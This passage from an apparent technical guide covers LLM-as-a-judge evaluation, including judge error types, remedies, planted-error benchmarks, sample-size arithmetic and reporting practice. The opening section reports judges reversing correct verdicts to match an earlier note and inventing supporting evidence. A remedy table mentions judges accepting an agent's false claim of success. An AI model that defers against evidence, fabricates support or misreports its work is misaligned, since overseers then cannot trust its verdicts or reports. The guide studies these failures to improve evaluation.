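- **Over-trust.** The judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to match the note.
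- **Hallucination.** The judge invents evidence or a requirement that supports the note.
- **Under-investigation.** The judge stops at the first sign that the note is right.

Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' overturned verdicts. Those judges also yielded to the notes more often when they had investigated for longer, so telling them to investigate more is unlikely to help. The overturned verdicts of the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B had a more mixed set of the three causes. The note that the agent had failed was usually more persuasive than the note that it had succeeded, so the bias mostly produced incorrect fail verdicts.

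Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that the note overturned and the percentage of wrong verdicts that it corrected.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 30 |
| One line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5 | 12 |
| Short guide to careful judging, drawn from the judge's past runs | 8 | 13 |
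| Instruction to cite evidence for every requirement | 16 | 19 |
| Second pass that rejects failures without cited evidence | 16 | 29 |

The one-line warning worked best, although the person who wrote it knew what kind of note the judge would see. It also removed more than half of the useful corrections, so Brown and colleagues advise against making a judge ignore all earlier opinions. But judges are usually right more often than wrong, which gives contradictory notes more correct verdicts to change than wrong ones. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 runs and every note contradicts it. Without a warning, the notes make about 14 correct verdicts wrong and correct 6 wrong ones. With the warning, they make 4 correct verdicts wrong and correct about 2 wrong ones. Leaving the notes out makes no correct verdicts wrong, and is safer unless the earlier reviewer is known to be more accurate than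 the judge.

The result matters for cascades and panels too. A developer who asks one judge to check another should withhold the first verdict until the second judge has reached its own. Notes attributed to an earlier language-model judge shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's findings substantially, though less than notes attributed to an expert did.

### A first remedy for each error

In the table, "tested" means someone measured the remedy's effect on the error or on a close equivalent. "Partly tested" means the evidence concerns overall accuracy or a mixture of errors, and "inferred" means the pairing of remedy and error follows from how the error arises.

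| Error | First remedy to try | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict on a word count, a strict format or another exact rule | Check it with a program | Tested |
| Different verdicts on different runs | Take the majority of three to five runs | Tested: most of six judges gained on coding trajectories |
| Deference to an earlier reviewer's verdict | Withhold that verdict, or warn the judge if it has to see it | Tested with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
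| Missed reference to an earlier turn | Supply the whole conversation and grade one criterion per call | Partly tested: large gains on multi-turn conversations, covering all types of criteria |
| Agent's false claim of success accepted | Give the judge the tool results and the final files | Partly tested: fewer errors overall on agents' work |
| Last screen given too much weight | Show screenshots from the whole run | Partly tested: higher overall accuracy |
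| Implied or partial content accepted | Use a strict prompt, but only for a judge with many wrong passes | Partly tested: changes from −9.2 to +11.8 points on coding |
| Related fact accepted as the right one | Use a judge with better knowledge of the subject | Partly tested: gpt-oss-120b made far fewer wrong passes than GPT-4o-mini in science |
| Requirement added by the judge | Tell the judge to accept equivalent wording and add nothing | Partly tested: a flexible prompt lowered five of six scores on coding |
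| One part of a compound criterion overlooked | Give each independent part its own criterion and call | Inferred |
| Conditional requirement enforced when its condition never arose | Leave the criterion out of the score | Inferred: developers recommend it from experience |
| Fault noticed but excused | State in the criterion which faults rule out a pass | Inferred |
| Persona judged by surface mannerisms | Describe what the character would know and say | Inferred |
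| Same wrong verdict from every judge | Have people label a sample and use it to revise the criterion or train the judge | Inferred |

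## Designing tests of judges around error types

Researchers have tested only three of those fourteen remedies on the error each is meant to fix, or on a close equivalent. Overall accuracy is a poor way to test the rest, because a rise in wrong fails can hide a fall in wrong passes. A useful test has enough cases of one error type to show whether that error became rarer, and enough of the opposite error to measure any increase in it.

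### Choosing the errors and finding the cases

Testing a judge on 60 met and 60 unmet criteria for each of RubricEval's 13 criterion types would require 1,560 labels. At the pace that Peng and colleagues report for RuVerBench (about 12 minutes a case), the labeling would take more than 300 hours, so most developers will have to choose a few types. It makes sense to start with errors that are frequent in their own material, then add rare ones that would do serious harm, such as passing an order that ignores a customer's allergy. Two errors that need the same fix can share a category.

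The developer can collect mistakes that models make naturally or plant mistakes on purpose. Pan and colleagues used natural failures for RubricEval because planted ones may not resemble those that occur in practice. But natural failures are unevenly distributed, and RubricEval may have as few as 75 cases about order among its 3,486. Unmet criteria can also be scarce. They make up 17% of the criteria in RuVerBench's coding half, so a developer sampling similar material at random would have to label about 350 criteria to find 60 unmet ones. A naturally bad answer also often has several faults, which makes it hard to tell which of them affected the judge's verdict.

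Developers can solve these problems by planting errors, changing one thing in a sound answer each time. They decide how many cases of each type to make and know what is wrong with each. However, the test may then reflect only one writer's idea of a mistake.

### Planted errors in Conditional Accuracy Profiles

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed design using planted errors. It uses 2,092 questions on medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge, each with a known correct answer. GPT-4o expanded the short answers into explanations and wrote a flawed version of each, with 523 cases of each error type.

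| Planted error | What GPT-4o changed |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Added one plausible but unsupported claim |
| Logical reversal | Flipped one relationship, such as cause and effect |
| Overclaim | Removed the hedging from a qualified statement |
| Omission | Deleted one essential condition, such as who should not take a drug |

The judge sees the sound answer and the flawed one and chooses the better. Each pair also has a more polished version and a version in which the flawed answer is about twice as long. The judge sees every pair in both orders. In these tests of style, length and position, a judge gets credit for a pair only if it chooses the sound answer both times. Measuring only consistency would overstate a judge's accuracy. GPT-4o-mini chose the same answer in both orders on 80.9% of pairs, but chose the sound answer both times on only 61.0%.

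Because the planted error is known, Li and colleagues could also check whether a judge that reached the right verdict had identified that error. This eighth measure depends on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the judges' explanations.

Li and colleagues tested seven judges and published the results in October 2026. Most scores on the full set were above 90%, which made the judges hard to tell apart, so they also reported results on 245 hard pairs that at least one judge got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on these pairs overall, at 89.7%, compared with 80.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On omissions, however, Sonnet scored 59.2%, 11.3 points below Haiku.

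That gap rests on 39 omissions, and the two judges' intervals overlap (46–72% for Sonnet, 56–83% for Haiku). It also vanished on another 139 pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made harder without reference to any judge's mistakes. Sonnet scored 36.7% on the 30 omissions in that set, and Haiku scored 33.3%. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because Gemini added a small flaw to the sound answer and extra correct facts to the flawed one, which may have made some of the "worse" answers better.

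The full set is stronger evidence. On all 523 omissions, Sonnet scored 86% and Haiku 93%, a difference too large to be due to chance. Sonnet scored at least 97% on each of the other three error types, so it was weakest on omissions.

Much of that weakness seems to depend on order. Sonnet gave two verdicts on each omission pair, so 86% accuracy means about 146 wrong verdicts. The hard subset contains the pairs that at least one judge got wrong with the sound answer first, and only 39 of them are omissions. So at least 107 of Sonnet's 146 mistakes must have come when the flawed answer was first. When Sonnet didn't notice the missing condition, it apparently tended to choose whichever answer it had read first. This order effect can't occur when a judge checks a single answer against a criterion.

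Judges' scores also depend on which model plants the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new flawed answers to 200 of the questions, the judges' scores fell by 17.8 points on average and by up to 40, although GPT-4o had rated the two sets about equally subtle. The judges' ranking stayed much the same on fabrications, reversals and overclaims, but not on omissions. Accuracy on planted errors is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on natural ones. It is safer to use planted errors to compare two judges, or two prompts for one judge, on the same cases, ideally with errors written by more than one model.

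### From pairs of answers to single criteria

Planting one error at a time, varying the presentation and reporting each error separately would all work for criterion verdicts, but Li and colleagues' scores don't carry over to them. One answer in each pair is always better, so the test can't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. A criterion also specifies what to look for, whereas Li and colleagues ask the judge only which answer is more accurate, complete and reliable.

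Li and colleagues note that rubric grading would need new definitions, especially for position. To test for position effects, a developer could move the relevant sentence from the start of the answer to the end, or reorder the criteria when a single call to the judge contains several.

An omission test for single criteria needs two versions of the criterion and two versions of the answer. For example, one answer about fever warns people with stomach ulcers not to take ibuprofen, and the other leaves the warning out.

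| Criterion | Answer with the warning | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can lower a fever | met | met |
| States that ibuprofen can lower a fever and warns people with stomach ulcers | met | not met |

A judge that overlooks omissions will wrongly pass the answer without the warning under the longer criterion. A judge that adds requirements will wrongly fail the same answer under the shorter one.

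If a test changes a criterion to see whether the judge changes its verdict, the new criterion must require a different verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the 2023 MT-Bench paper) kept HealthBench answers fixed and used a small model, Mistral-7B, to reverse the meaning of the criteria. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, and the paper treats all other pairs as failures. But reversing a criterion doesn't always reverse the correct verdict. If "recommends rest" becomes "advises against rest", an answer that never mentions rest fails both. Only a strict negation, such as "does not recommend rest", guarantees that the correct verdict changes.

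*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) has five judges compare each pair of answers under three sets of instructions and in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per item. One set of instructions makes any material error grounds for rejection. A judge that changes its verdict under those instructions may be applying them correctly, so only swapping the order of the answers is a pure test of stability.

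### Planned bad answers and misleading good looks

*Autorubric* includes a test set, CHARM-100, that plants whole bad answers instead of single errors. A language model wrote 100 short chatbot conversations and labelled them on six criteria: factual accuracy, satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness, specificity and length. Many answers are deliberately good on one criterion and bad on another, such as a false claim in natural prose or correct advice in robotic prose. A judge that grades by general impression will get one of the two criteria wrong. The 28 inaccurate answers include outdated facts, invented studies and true statements arranged to support a false conclusion.

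In early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash judged factual accuracy correctly in 87.0% of the answers. It wrongly failed 2 of the 72 accurate answers and wrongly passed 11 of the 28 inaccurate ones. On length, it identified 14 of the 20 answers that were too brief and 2 of the 14 that were too long. It also rated answers too highly on the graded criteria, labelling 31 of the 34 "moderately helpful" answers "very helpful".

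Some of these mismatches may come from the labels, which the model assigned while writing the answers. A second set of labels for 50 items, made without seeing the first, agreed with it at a kappa of 0.62 on factual accuracy and 0.51 on length, where what counts as too long is partly a matter of taste.

CHARM-100 gives every judge the same rubric, so it can't show how much a poor rubric contributes to errors. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the rubric. They selected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, favouring complex instructions, flawed reasoning and pairs whose worse answer looks better because it is longer, more neatly formatted or more confident. Experts wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. Judges then chose the better answer with no rubric, with their own rubric or with the experts' rubric. The table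 gives their accuracy in percent.

| Judge (2026) | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |

Most errors disappeared when the judge had a good rubric. Those that remained include cases where the preference was ambiguous and cases where the judge misapplied the criteria. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, judges let a better explanation outweigh a mandatory requirement, counted criteria instead of respecting their priority, or broke a tie with a consideration that wasn't in the rubric. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating mandatory criteria from optional ones or giving each criterion an explicit weight. A program could then apply those priorities to separate verdicts on each criterion, but it would still need a rule for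 ties. *RubricBench* labels which answer is better, not which criteria each answer meets, so it doesn't provide rates of wrong passes and wrong fails on individual criteria.

### Hard cases and disputed cases

Labelling cases on which several judges disagree finds more errors for the same effort, but it has the drawbacks already seen in RubricEval. Scores are lower than the judges' everyday accuracy, the test misses mistakes that all the judges make, and it is biased against the judges used to select the cases.

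A developer can avoid most of these problems by also labelling a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree. Suppose judges disagree on 2,000 of 10,000 criteria, and people label 200 criteria from each group. A new judge is right on 70% of the disputed sample and 97% of the rest. Its estimated accuracy in ordinary use is:

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 97% = 91.6%

The margin of error is about 2.3 points, slightly smaller than the 2.7 points from 400 criteria chosen at random. The developer also gets 200 disputed cases to study instead of about 80, and can find shared mistakes in the sample of agreed cases.

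People may also disagree on a label. Pan et al. and Peng et al. both left out cases without a clear answer. They acknowledge that, as a result, RubricEval may lack some genuinely hard cases and RuVerBench doesn't measure all the ambiguity that judges meet in deployment. Discarding these cases makes the remaining labels cleaner, but a deployed judge still has to return a verdict on unclear criteria.

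As with persona labels, reporting disputed cases separately is better than discarding them. The developer should also state how the judge handles them. If people remain divided on 50 criteria and the judge returns "met" on 40 of them, it usually decides disputed criteria in the response's favor. This tendency matters if the verdicts will serve as training rewards.

Disputed cases can also expose a fault in the labels. In *Autorubric*'s test on chemistry exams, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdict on only 5 of 32 answers for the criterion "partially explains" a relationship. The paper concludes that the judge was too generous with partial credit. But a separate criterion, worth twice as many points, covers the full explanation. The graders may have ticked "partially explains" only when they had not ticked "fully explains", a rule that a judge given only the first criterion could not have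 applied.

### How many cases are enough

For a judge with accuracy p on n independent cases, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a judge that is 80% accurate, a test of 60 cases has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 680 cases, so 60 cases can reveal a large weakness but are too few to detect a small improvement. The same calculation applies separately to each error type, because the rate of wrong passes is measured only on cases where the criterion is unmet, and the rate of wrong fails only on cases where it is met.

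Many published categories are smaller than this. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* reports the ranges given for it below, and the other ranges come from a similar calculation suited to small samples.

| Category and judge | Cases | Accuracy | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard logical reversals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (October 2026) | 16 | 86.7% | 70–100% |
| Hard omissions, Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2026) | 39 | 70.5% | 56–83% |
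| CHARM-100 inaccurate answers, Gemini 3 Flash (early 2026) | 28 | 60.7% | 42–76% |
| CHARM-100 overlong answers, Gemini 3 Flash (early 2026) | 14 | 14.3% | 4–40% |

Gemini 3 Flash clearly misses most overlong answers, but it might catch as few as 5% or as many as 35% of them. In *Autorubric*'s chemistry results, which have about 30 answers per criterion, the kappa for one criterion with 84.4% accuracy could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.82.

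The margins of error are wider still when cases are related. If a test has 60 criteria, three for each of 20 answers, the judge can make several errors by misreading one answer. The usual adjustment divides the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of criteria per answer and r is the correlation between the judge's errors on the same answer. With r = 0.3, the 60 criteria count as about 38, and the margin grows from 10 to nearly 13 points. *Autorubric* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed in 36.7% of 30 comparisons on quantitative criteria in research reports, but those comparisons used only 10 criteria, each applied to three systems.

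Testing two judges or prompts on the same cases makes better use of a small sample, because only the cases on which they differ matter. Suppose a new prompt corrects 9 errors in 60 cases and introduces 3. Accuracy rises by 10 points, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time even if the prompt made no real difference. A split of 11 to 1 would be convincing evidence that it did.

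### What to report

*RubricCraft* (2026) cites earlier research showing that most benchmarks omit significance tests and that wrong labels can change how models rank. A short table for each judge would let readers check for both problems. The figures here are invented, with 60 unmet and 60 met criteria per type.

| Criterion type | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Human agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
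| Order | 6 of 60: 10% (5–20%) | 3 of 60: 5% (2–14%) | 0.92 |
| Omitted condition | 18 of 60: 30% (20–43%) | 3 of 60: 5% (2–14%) | 0.78 |
| Persona | 12 of 60: 20% (12–32%) | 12 of 60: 20% (12–32%) | 0.55 |

This judge needs improvement on omissions. Its persona errors are harder to interpret because people often disagree about persona. Readers can recalculate the ranges from the counts, and the table should also give the number of disputed cases left out.

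Measuring a judge's error rate for each error type also helps prevent mistakes when correcting its accuracy figures later. Li and colleagues tried to correct each judge's overall accuracy and its accuracy on each of the four planted errors, using error rates measured on the whole test. Of the 35 corrected figures, 30 exceeded 100%. They think this happened because the cases for each planted error were easier than the test as a whole.

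The report should identify the judge exactly and give the date of the test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists model names as the providers' systems return them, such as "deepseek-v4-pro-0813", which distinguishes releases that share a public name. The report should also give the full prompt, the number of criteria per call, any worked examples and the number of votes. On 80 CHARM-100 answers in early 2026, the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B judged factual accuracy correctly 26.2% to 70.0% of the time depending on such settings, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 88.8% and 90.0%. The judge should be tested again whenever its model or prompt changes.

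### When to revise the taxonomy

A growing "other" category is the clearest sign that a taxonomy no longer fits. *Autorubric* sorted criteria for research reports by keyword, and 6.6% of the comparisons between its two judges fell under "other". The judges disagreed on 23.0% of those, close to the overall rate of 21.5%, so the category probably contained no special problem. A much higher rate would have been a reason to read the cases and look for a new error type.

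New kinds of errors can end up in an existing category instead of "other". The judge for the coffee-ordering agent put nearly all its notes about carts and confirmations under brand voice. A developer should therefore also read a sample from the broadest category, and have two people sort the same errors independently. If they keep confusing two categories, the developer should clarify the definitions or merge the categories. If errors in one category need different fixes, the developer should split it.

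Some errors become rare as judges improve. GPT-4o was weak on order in March 2026, but o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b were not. The developer can then move most of the labelling budget to other errors, keeping a small set of old cases to check whether a new model or a cheaper prompt brings the error back. A judge that makes no mistakes on 60 such cases could still have an error rate of up to about 5%.

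Changing the categories breaks comparisons with earlier results. If "omitted condition" is split into "missing warning" and "missing exception", a lower count in either new category than in the old one doesn't show that the judge has improved. The developer should sort a sample of old errors under both sets of categories, or keep the original cases and sort them all again under the new set.
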